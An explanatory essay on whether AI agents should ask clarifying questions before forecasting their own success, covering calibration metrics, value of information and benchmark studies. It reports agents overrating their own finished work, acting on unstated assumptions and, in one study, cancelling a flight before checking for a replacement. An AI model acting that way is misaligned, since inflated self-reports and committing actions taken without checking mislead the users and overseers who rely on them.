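# Teaching AI agents to ask for missing context before they predict their own success

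## Success forecasts, missing context and the argument for asking first

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, or talking to a user. Before the agent starts, the user can ask it for a success forecast, which is its stated probability of completing the task. A forecast is useful when failure would have serious consequences, because the user can withhold the task, supervise it closely or give it to someone else.

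These forecasts tend to be much too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent predicted a 77% success rate on coding tasks when the true rate was 22%. The outcome of a task may depend partly on facts that nobody gave the agent, such as the software version a client runs or the budget for a trip. These facts are called missing context, and a question that asks the user for them is a clarifying question. One proposal is to teach agents to spot missing context and ask for it before they forecast. Whether that would help depends partly on probability theory and partly on how agents behave.

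### What the forecast is conditional on

The idea of asking a language model for this kind of number comes from work on question answering. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the "probability that I know", which is the chance of answering a given question correctly, judged without reference to any proposed answer. For each training question they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share of correct ones as the target. Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

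P(IS) = P(agent succeeds on the task | information state)

The bar means "given", and the information state is all the information available to the forecaster when it makes the forecast. For a coding agent, that may include the task description, the existing code, a record of the work so far or a finished patch. In Kaddour and colleagues' set-up, the forecaster is a separate copy of the model that does the work, so the two can have different information states. If only one of them receives a user's answer, that answer may improve only the work or only the forecast.

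Kadavath and colleagues asked a model with 52 billion parameters which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The model's P(IK), its forecast of whether it knew the answer, was 18%. When they placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the same question, P(IK) rose to 78%. Both forecasts were reasonable given what the model had seen, so the correct forecast for a task depends on the information available to the forecaster.

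The information a model has also depends on when it states its confidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish in-advance confidence, which a model states before trying a task, from after-the-fact confidence in finished work. The proposal to ask first concerns in-advance confidence. When Barkan and colleagues offered models small contracts that paid for success and charged for failure, the models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own forecasts, but poor because those forecasts were too high. This gives some reason to think that better forecasts would lead to better decisions without any other changes.

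### Scoring forecasts

Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success on each of five tasks and 40% on each of five others. It then succeeds on three of the first five and one of the second five.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so forecasts of 80% should come true 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It groups forecasts of similar confidence, takes the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the success rates are 60% and 20%, and the gap is 20 points in both groups, so the ECE is 0.20.

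The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. After a forecast of 80%, a success scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a failure scores 0.64. The ten tasks average 0.24, while always forecasting 50% gives 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. This also makes it a candidate reward for training.

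AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

A second forecaster gives each of the ten tasks a 40% chance of success, matching the overall success rate. Its ECE is zero, its AUROC is 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.24, the same as the first agent's. The first agent can partly tell easy tasks from hard ones but overstates its chances on both, while the second gets the average right but doesn't distinguish between tasks. Subtracting 20 percentage points from each of the first agent's forecasts would bring its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.20. Its AUROC would stay at 0.71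 because the ranking of the tasks would not change.

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains the tie. It has since become a standard method in forecast verification, according to Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. In the form that Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, gives, it amounts to:

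Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the overall success rate. It depends on the tasks and the agent's skill, not on the forecasts. Resolution is the average squared distance between r and the success rate among tasks that received the same forecast, so it grows as the forecasts separate likely successes from likely failures. Reliability is the average squared distance between each forecast and the success rate among tasks that received it. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so a higher value is worse. The first agent's score is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.04 and the second's is 0.24 − 0 + 0. They are equal because the first agent's overstated forecasts cancel its gain from telling tasks apart.

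### One question about a database

A client runs version A or version B of a database, and as far as the agent knows the two are equally likely. The agent has a script that succeeds 90% of the time on A and 10% of the time on B.

If the agent does not ask, it should forecast 50%. Over many such clients, half the runs succeed, so the forecast is calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the agent asks and leaves the script unchanged, it forecasts 90% to clients on A and 10% to clients on B. The expected score on either version is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The agent might also rewrite the script for clients on B, so that the script succeeds 90% of the time on both versions.

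| What the agent does | Forecast on A / B | Success on A / B | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not ask | 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Asks, keeps the script | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Asks, adapts the script | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

An ignorant forecaster, then, can be perfectly calibrated. When the agent asks and keeps its script, the whole gain of 0.16 is resolution, because reliability was already zero. More generally, Pohle (2020) explains in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that a forecaster with no specific knowledge who always states the overall average makes no systematic mistakes and has zero resolution. Pohle also proves that if one forecast contains all the information in another, and perhaps more, its resolution is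 at least as high. The two resolutions are equal only when the extra information doesn't change the best forecast. Learning the client's office address, for example, presumably wouldn't change it. These points also hold beyond squared error, since *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the same split to every strictly proper score.

Ignorance and overconfidence are therefore different faults. An agent that says 80% without knowing the version has an expected Brier score of 0.34, of which 0.09 is the reliability term. It could remove that 0.09 without asking anything, by saying 50% instead. It can remove another 0.16 only by learning the version. Whether that second reduction matters depends on the decision. A contractor planning a hundred such jobs can manage with the average success rate, but a client deciding whether to run the script tonight needs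 to know which case applies.

Resolution is also of little use to an agent that misreads the answer. One of Pohle's imaginary forecasters has all the relevant information but reverses its sign. The equivalent here is an agent that mixes up the versions and predicts 10% on A and 90% on B. Its resolution is still 0.16 because its forecasts separate the two groups of clients, but its reliability rises to 0.64 and its Brier score to 0.73, far worse than the score of the agent that never asked.

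The last row of the table shows the difference between asking to forecast better and asking to do better. The agent that keeps its script and the agent that adapts it both have a Brier score of 0.09, but the first leaves half its clients with a script that fails nine times in ten, while the second serves everyone well. The adapting agent's forecasts have no resolution and an AUROC of 0.5, because once the script fits both versions there is nothing left to tell apart. Its Brier score fell because success became more common, which shrank the uncertainty term. An experimenter who lets agents ask questions and then sees lower Brier scores therefore has to check whether the success rate also changed, to avoid mistaking better work for better forecasting.

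### Asking, looking up, abstaining and guessing

A forecast of 50% does not show why the agent is unsure. It might know that the client runs version A and have a script that works there half the time, in which case asking the client would not help. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, objects to single confidence numbers because they mix the difficulty of an action, which calls for care, with gaps in the request, which call for a question. Matsnev has the agent report confidence in its next action separately from uncertainty about whether the user's goal is fully specified. The agent asks a clarifying question when its uncertainty about the request passes a threshold.

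The traditional statistical categories of uncertainty don't fit this distinction well. They are epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing can reduce. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this division breaks down once an agent can talk to its user. For example, the client's version is effectively random to an agent that cannot ask about it, but becomes a fact the agent can find out once it can ask.

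Many missing facts are in material the agent can already reach, so it can look them up with a tool call instead of asking. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) give the example of a purchasing agent that lacks a specification, which may be in earlier orders or known only to the manager. Searching takes time and can fail, while asking uses the manager's attention. Each failed search also makes it less likely that the specification is in the orders. Suppose there is an even chance that the old orders contain it, and that one search finds it half the time if it is there. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the first search has a 25% chance of success, a second search after one failure has a 17% chance, and a third after two failures has a 10% chance. At some point it makes more sense to ask. The agent can also do both, and withdraw its question if the search succeeds before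 the manager replies.

Abstaining means declining to go ahead, but usage differs on whether it includes asking for clarification. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, counts both clarification requests and outright refusals. This suits its purpose, since in both cases the agent refrains from an action it should not take. The difference matters for forecasting, because a refusal ends the attempt with the agent no better informed, while a question gives it new information if the user answers. The paper also distinguishes tools that only read or check things from tools that commit, meaning that they change something in the world. This distinction affects when an agent should ask. Some agents in the study cancelled a flight, then discovered that no suitable replacement existed, and reported the problem only when it was too late for a question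 to save the booking.

The agent's remaining option is to fill the gap with an assumption and carry on. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that Qwen's and Google's models often did this without stating the assumption, while the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state theirs. Stating the assumption at least gives the user a chance to object. In the paper's example of an unstated one, a traveller who relies on public transport books a place to stay from an agent's plan, then finds out that the plan assumes a car. In the database example, an agent that assumes version A without saying so will forecast a 90% chance of success, which is right for its script but wrong for half its clients.

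### The argument in five premises

The case for asking first needs all of the following to be true.

1. Success on the task depends on facts the agent lacks.
2. The agent can identify those facts.
3. It will ask for them.
4. It will use the answers in its work.
5. Its forecast will then move with its real chance of success.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

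An agent may fail for reasons other than missing facts. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tests data-science agents on ambiguously framed tasks and lets them ask for clarification. For most combinations of model and task set, asking did not fully restore performance to its level on fully specified versions of the tasks. The remaining failures came from execution. An agent that cannot write the script gains little from learning the version, except a more accurate estimate of its chance of success.

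Identifying the right facts to ask about is harder than asking questions. *Ambig-DS* found that agents could use a clarification once they had it but could not reliably tell when they needed one. When a policy made asking easy, they also asked questions on tasks that were already fully specified. In one task set, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of simulated users, recorded 609 questions across all its models. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

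An agent may also not ask at all. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, where users' omissions were concentrated, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked in more than 5% of cases. These low rates don't show whether the agents missed the gaps or noticed them and didn't ask, because the record looks the same either way.

The answers an agent receives may be wrong. In that benchmark, 9% of the simulated users' replies contradicted the task, and cases with a contradictory reply scored 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. Even sound replies may not help. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human answers to the questions of one model, Qwen-72B, did not improve its performance. Only 42% of those questions were relevant to the task, so the choice of questions was partly responsible.

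An agent's forecasts can improve even if it doesn't use the answer in its work. The agent that asks about the database but keeps its script still forecasts better. An agent can also ask, adapt its script and serve its clients well while its forecasts remain poor. That is acceptable to a user who mainly wants the job done, but someone deciding whether to let the agent try at all needs an accurate forecast.

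The forecast itself depends on the final premise, which can fail in more than one way. Suppose the agent that said 80% without knowing the version goes up to 95% on hearing "version A" and stays at 80% on hearing "version B". It now has all the information it needs, yet its Brier score is still 0.34, and its ECE has risen from 0.30 to 0.375. Another agent might adapt its script for version B but fail to account for the adaptation in its forecast, giving 10% when its real chance is 90%. Its score would be 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% without asking. So the agent has to predict what it will do with the answer as well as what the answer implies for its present plan. Qwen-72B made the more familiar error of overconfidence. After it received answers in the reference games, its confidence rose, while its accuracy fell slightly in most conditions.

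## How well agents predict their own success without asking

Google's Gemini 3 Pro made the 77% forecast against a 22% success rate. That was its average when it judged finished patches, the sets of code changes that an agent submits as its solution. Its forecasts before the work began were even further off, averaging 99%. Whether questions would help depends on whether such errors occur because the agent lacks facts about the task or because it misjudges what it can do with the facts it has.

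### Forecasts before the work

Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of problems in software projects. The solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. The forecaster was a separate copy of the model doing the work, and it could read the project's files and search its version history. Before the work, it could not run code or tests, because the researchers wanted it to judge the task's difficulty, not a half-finished solution. After the work, it also saw the patch.

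| Model | Success rate | Mean forecast before | Mean forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The AUROC figures are imprecise because they are based on only 22 to 35 successes per model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Opus 4.5, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. All three models told successes from failures slightly better before seeing the patch than after, but no single difference is statistically significant.

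Forecasts made before starting the work had Brier scores of 0.33 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Opus 4.5, all worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Asking a second model would not have helped much, because all three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence on much shorter tasks. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to forecast their success on 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python programming problems. The prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that they couldn't use it to solve a task before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at ranking tasks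 by how likely they were to succeed. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weaker to the stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

A stronger model can also look better calibrated simply because it succeeds more often. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared a large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. The tasks involved typing commands into a terminal, for example to configure a system or repair code. Each model saw only the text of a task and forecast its own success five times, and the researchers averaged the forecasts. The model then attempted the task up to 32 times, which gives a much more reliable estimate of its real chance of success than a single attempt.

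On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 forecast an average success rate of about 86% and achieved 73%, Tmax-9B forecast about 77% and achieved 55%, and Qwen3.5-9B forecast about 80% and achieved 42%. They were overconfident by 13, 22 and 38 percentage points respectively, and most of the difference between them came from their success rates, which varied much more than their forecasts. Although GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, its Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have earned by stating its overall success rate every time. On the harder benchmark, all three models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

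### Forecasts during and after the work

As an agent works, it gathers information without the user's help by reading files, running commands and encountering errors. By Pohle's result, this information can't lower the resolution of the best possible forecast and may raise it, but there is no guarantee that the agent will make that forecast.

Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts when the working copy had taken 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which is below its true success rate of 27%. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%. The researchers call this "cold feet" because confidence fell about as much on tasks the agents solved as on those they failed. Opus 4.5's confidence even fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 while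 its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its forecasts became better calibrated but no better at separating successes from failures. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

Barkan and colleagues had the working agent forecast its own success. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of software problems, with up to 70 tool calls each. The agent estimated its chance of eventual success after every call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent in its prompt that they were testing its estimates, not its success. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better at the end than after the first call. Models that could reason before answering did no better than the others.

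Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first improved their AUROC. It then rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC dropped below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

Oddly, confidence rose during the work in one study and fell in the other. The studies differ in their models and tasks, and also in whose work the forecaster judges. Kaddour and colleagues' forecaster reads another copy's unfinished work and is prompted to consider signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues' agents judge their own progress. Matsnev also found stated confidence above the success rate, with three prompting methods, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. That would fit the rising confidence of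 the Sonnet models, though neither of the first two studies tests it directly.

An agent's confidence after it finishes a task is sometimes a useful signal of whether it succeeded. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, followed five open-weight models through research tasks, most of which required long web searches. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, against a success rate of 31%. The mean AUROC was no higher than 0.60 at that point, but 0.85 at the end. The agents often switched from one line of search to another, doing so at least once in 87% of the attempts on one benchmark. Confidence in a line of search that the agent later drops is of little use for predicting whether the final answer will be right.

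Agents switched direction less often on terminal tasks, where early commands change files and so constrain later steps. On these tasks, AUROC for the three models that Li and colleagues tested was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. These scores are much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 for finished patches on SWE-bench Pro. One possible reason is that the agents in Li and colleagues' study had done the work themselves, whereas the patch reviewers saw only the result. Although the agents' confidence ranked their attempts well, it was not well calibrated. On the research tasks, it still averaged 65% at the end.

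### Telling the forecaster to find bugs

A forecaster that looks for evidence that a patch works will often find some, so Kaddour and colleagues tried a different prompt, which told it to look for bugs and gaps before estimating the patch's chance of success. On one task, the patch was a plausible one-line addition that turned out to fail. The forecaster gave it an 85% chance of success with the ordinary prompt. With the bug-finding prompt, it found that later code would still leave the new field out of the output, and gave 25%.

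Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt lowered the average forecast to about 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Opus 4.5. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30, from 0.66 to 0.53 and from 0.37 to 0.24, respectively. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

When most attempts fail, anything that lowers every forecast will improve calibration. To test whether the bug-finding prompt did more than that, the researchers subtracted each patch's bug-finding forecast from its ordinary forecast, then averaged the drops separately for patches that passed and patches that failed. A larger average drop for the failed patches would mean that the prompt had helped the reviewer recognise failures, while equal drops would mean that it had only made the reviewer more pessimistic.

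| Model | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value | AUROC, ordinary → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt added no visible signal. A statistical correction called Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated forecasts to observed outcomes, reduced the ordinary forecasts' ECE to 0.01 without a bug hunt. Forecasts that discriminate so little presumably all end up near the overall success rate after this correction, which is enough to bring ECE close to zero. For Gemini and Opus 4.5, the larger drops on failing patches suggest a real gain in discrimination, but with p-values of 0.18 and 0.09, they could also be due to chance.

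Both reviewers had the same patch and files, so the extra signal, if it is real, came from reading them more critically. The first reviewer would not have learned about the missing output field from a user's answer, because the evidence was already in the code.

### Newer models

The models in these coding studies are no longer current, and results for their successors are mixed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to score their own work on ProgramBench, where an agent rewrites a program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually underrated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

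Opus 5's caution may be partly due to how it was asked. The researchers asked the two older models for a score as part of the task, but asked Opus 5 and Sol in a separate message after the work was done. Opus 5 was also not always cautious. When the program was PHP's own source code, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70%, and the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

Answers to questions show a similar split between developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. This fits the improving trend among Claude models on BigCodeBench, but not the forecasts on SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 was as overconfident as GPT-5.2-Codex before starting work. All these newer figures describe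 confidence in finished work or a given answer, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts an agent makes before it starts.

### Ignorance of the task and misjudged ability

Suppose a client again runs version A or version B of a database, with equal probability. This time the agent's script succeeds 60% of the time on A and 20% of the time on B, but the agent believes the figures are 90% and 50%. Its forecast should average over the versions:

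P(success) = P(A) × P(success | A) + P(B) × P(success | B)

Ignorance of the task is uncertainty about which version the client runs. Misjudged ability is a wrong belief about how often the script works on a version the agent knows. If the agent doesn't ask, it forecasts 70% when its real chance is 40%. If it asks, it forecasts 90% on A and 50% on B, and it is still 30 points too high on both. The expected Brier scores are:

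| | Does not ask | Asks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its optimism | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Lowers every forecast by 30 points | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Asking improves the score by 0.04 and correcting the optimism improves it by 0.09. Neither can do the other's work.

An agent can also be overconfident because it doesn't notice that information is missing, as when it simply assumes version A. We therefore can't tell from a high forecast alone what caused it. The cause is easier to identify on tasks that leave out little information.

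Each BigCodeBench task description states what the function should do, what it should take and return, and which libraries to import, and includes an example. A user would have little to add, yet every model that Barkan and colleagues tested on these tasks was overconfident. SWE-bench Pro gives weaker evidence of the same kind, because the forecasters could read the whole repository, but a repository may not show what the person who reported the problem wanted.

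Comparing different models on the same task is another way to separate the two faults. On a terminal task about user authentication, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 were given the same text and both forecast 88%. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Since GLM-5.2 usually succeeded without any answer from a user, Qwen3.5-9B's failures are hard to attribute to a gap in the request. On another task Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its forecasts do reflect some of its limits. However, subtracting a fixed amount from them would not correct both errors.

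Suvarna and colleagues also had a language model classify the failed attempts. The most common faults in every model included repeating steps that had not helped, not checking the result thoroughly enough, and contradicting an explicit instruction. An agent with the last of these faults does not need to ask a clarifying question, because it has already read the instruction.

Runtime forecasts are a particularly clear example of an agent lacking knowledge about itself. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to predict how long they would take on ProgramBench tasks, first with only the task prompt, then with the documentation added, and finally with a sandbox where they could try things out. The extra information did not consistently reduce the error, and it made Sol predict longer runtimes. Sol needed to know about its own habit of stopping after about thirty minutes, almost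 regardless of the program's complexity.

Missing facts do matter in some cases. One SWE-bench Pro task required a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, one forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was that it didn't know the setting's exact name in the underlying Chromium software. Another forecaster gave 82% after reading a plausible patch, but the patch failed. Even here, documentation would probably have been a better source than the user, who may never have seen the internal name.

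The first premise, that success depends on facts the agent lacks, is therefore true of some tasks but cannot explain overconfidence in general. A clarifying question can supply missing facts about the task, and so correct overconfidence that comes from an unnoticed assumption. It usually can't correct an agent's misjudgment of its own ability, because the user rarely knows how often this agent succeeds at this kind of work. But a user might know that earlier attempts failed, which is evidence about ability. An answer can also make the task easier, which raises the agent's real chance of success towards its inflated forecast. The gap then shrinks even though the agent judges its own ability no better than before.

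Correcting an agent's misjudgment of its ability takes evidence of how it performs, and asking it to assess itself is a poor substitute. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, asked older models to rate their skill at tasks such as predicting a person's characteristics from survey data. These ratings were a comparatively unreliable guide to performance. The spread of the models' later predictions was more informative, even without the correct answers to check them against. A record of past successes and failures can also help, and it made some models less overconfident in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent's confidence against the outcomes of its own attempts. Barkan and colleagues point out that better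 self-forecasts would also help people who misuse agents, because an agent that foresees its failures can avoid actions that might expose a cyberattack.

Missing context may well account for more of agents' overconfidence in everyday requests than it does on coding benchmarks, where much of the overconfidence comes from misjudged ability. Benchmark tasks must be gradable by a program, so their descriptions tend to specify what counts as success. A person who asks an agent to book a trip or set up a database has no such reason to give a complete description. The agent would also have many more possible questions to choose from.

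## Which missing facts are worth a question

An agent that is about to migrate a client's database could ask many questions, such as which version the client runs, where the servers are, and how much traffic to expect tonight. It would learn something new from each answer, but most answers wouldn't change its plan. Decision theory and statistics each offer a way to measure a question's value, and the choice of measure can change which question the agent should ask.

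### Value and information

The client again runs version A or version B with equal probability, but this time the agent can choose between two scripts. The fast script succeeds 90% of the time on A and 10% on B. The careful script succeeds 60% of the time on either. Without asking, the agent should run the careful script, because the fast one would succeed only 50% of the time on average. If it asks which version the client runs, it can use the fast script on A and the careful script on B, and succeed 75% of the time on average, which is 15 percentage points better than without asking.

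Those 15 points are the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before deciding. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the idea in a 1961 book on statistical decisions, as did Ronald Howard in a 1966 paper. For an agent that only wants to complete its task, the value of a question q is:

VOI(q) = Σ P(answer) × best P(success | answer) − best P(success)

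The sum runs over the possible answers, and "best" means under the plan with the highest chance of success. Here the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.15. If the agent's probabilities are right, the value is never negative before subtracting the burden of asking, because the agent can always keep its old plan after hearing the answer.

Expected information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about a target from hearing the answer. Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a measure of what an experiment teaches:

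EIG(q) = H(target) − Σ P(answer) × H(target | answer)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities carry 1 bit and eight carry 3 bits.

Two more facts are unknown. The database may be in any of eight data centres, but its location doesn't affect either script's success rate. Traffic tonight is equally likely to be light or heavy. Light traffic raises every success rate by 10 points, and heavy traffic lowers every rate by 10.

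| Question | Information gained about the client's set-up | Success without asking | Success after asking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which data centre? | 3 bits | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Which version? | 1 bit | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Light or heavy traffic? | 1 bit | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The data-centre question removes the most uncertainty, but its answer changes nothing. It helps to count only the uncertainty about which script is better. By that measure, the data centre yields no information and the version yields 1 bit. However, bits still don't measure how much the choice of script matters. If the careful script succeeded only 11% of the time, the version would still determine which script was better, so asking about it would still yield 1 bit but would raise the success rate only from 50% to 50.5%.

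Asking about the version is most valuable, at almost 19 points, when the probability of A is 62.5%, because the two scripts are then equally likely to succeed and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Uncertainty about the version is greatest at a different point, when A and B are equally likely.

The answer to the traffic question never changes which script the agent should run, but it moves the forecast for the careful script from 60% to either 70% or 50%, which lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01. It can also change the client's decision. Suppose the client values waiting until tomorrow as much as a 55% chance of success tonight. The client would then go ahead in light traffic and wait in heavy traffic, which makes the question worth 2.5 percentage points. A question's value therefore depends on the decision, and an agent choosing a plan may need different facts from a client choosing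 whether to let it try.

### Forecasting before asking

"Ask before you predict" sounds circular once the formula is written out. The agent needs to know the success rate of each script on each version before it can tell whether the version is worth asking about, so it has to forecast before it asks. These forecasts are provisional and conditional, though. The agent doesn't need to know which version the client runs in order to estimate what would happen on each. The procedure is:

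1. List the unknown facts that might affect success.
2. For each possible answer, find the best plan and forecast its chance of success.
3. Weight those forecasts by the probability of each answer.
4. Subtract the best chance of success without asking, then the cost of asking.
5. If the result is positive for any question, ask the best one and repeat. Otherwise proceed and state the forecast.

If interrupting the client is as bad as losing 8 points of success, the 15-point gain from asking about the version leaves a net gain of 7 points, so the agent should ask. If the agent were already 90% sure of version A, the fast script would succeed 82% of the time without asking, and asking would raise that to 87%. That 5-point gain is too small to justify the interruption, so the agent should run the fast script and forecast 82%. In the original case, a 30% chance that the client doesn't know the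 version would reduce the expected gain from 15 points to 10.5.

Once the client answers "version A", the agent's final forecast is the 90% it worked out in step 2. The conditional forecasts can also be checked for consistency without a user. If an agent considers A and B equally likely and gives the fast script 90% on A, 10% on B and 80% overall, it has contradicted itself, because the first two forecasts average 50%.

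Some kinds of overconfidence affect this calculation more than others. An agent that overrates both scripts on both versions by 10 points still computes a value of 15 points, because the error cancels in the subtraction, and it still asks the right question. Overrating a plan only in the case where it fails does more damage. An agent that believes the fast script works 60% of the time on B expects no gain from asking, because the fast script looks at least as good as the careful one on either version. It runs the fast script and forecasts a 75% chance of success, but succeeds half the time.

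Listing the possible questions may be the hardest step, because an agent can't compute the value of a question it hasn't thought of. Some gaps also appear only after work has begun. *HiL Bench* withholds information from software and database tasks in such a way that agents discover the gaps by running code and exploring the environment. On such tasks, the agent has to repeat the procedure whenever it finds something new.

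### How agents estimate these quantities

Real tasks don't come with tables of success rates, so recent systems approximate a question's value. The most direct way to measure information gain is to see which questions would tell possible solutions apart. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a set of candidate solutions and a handful of candidate questions. For every question, the system works out the answer each candidate would imply, then asks the question whose answers divide the candidates most evenly. With 20 candidates, a yes-or-no question that splits them ten and ten gains 1 bit, while one that separates one candidate from the other 19 gains about 0.29 bits.

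In a guessing game about animals, older GPT models reached the right answer sooner with questions chosen this way than with questions they simply generated. The method also produced more accurate programs when the questions were test cases for code. The advantage was smaller for more capable models, which presumably generated better questions to begin with. In the animal game, treating every candidate as equally likely worked better than using the model's own probabilities, which were too high for some animals.

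The method scores a question by how much information it gives about the solution, so a question gets credit for separating two programs even if the user would accept both. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not determine whether a task is ambiguous enough to need a question or when to stop asking.

Agents that use tools have more structured unknowns, because a tool call has named parameters and each one is either filled in or missing. "Cancel my subscription", for example, leaves open which service the user means and whether to pause it or end it for good. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE-Agent, a system that gives a parameter a certainty of 1 if the user specified it, 1/n if it has n possible values, and a tiny number if the possibilities are unlimited. It multiplies these certainties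 to score each candidate call, so a call missing one parameter with three possible values and another with four scores 1/12. The value of a question is the expected rise in the best call's score.

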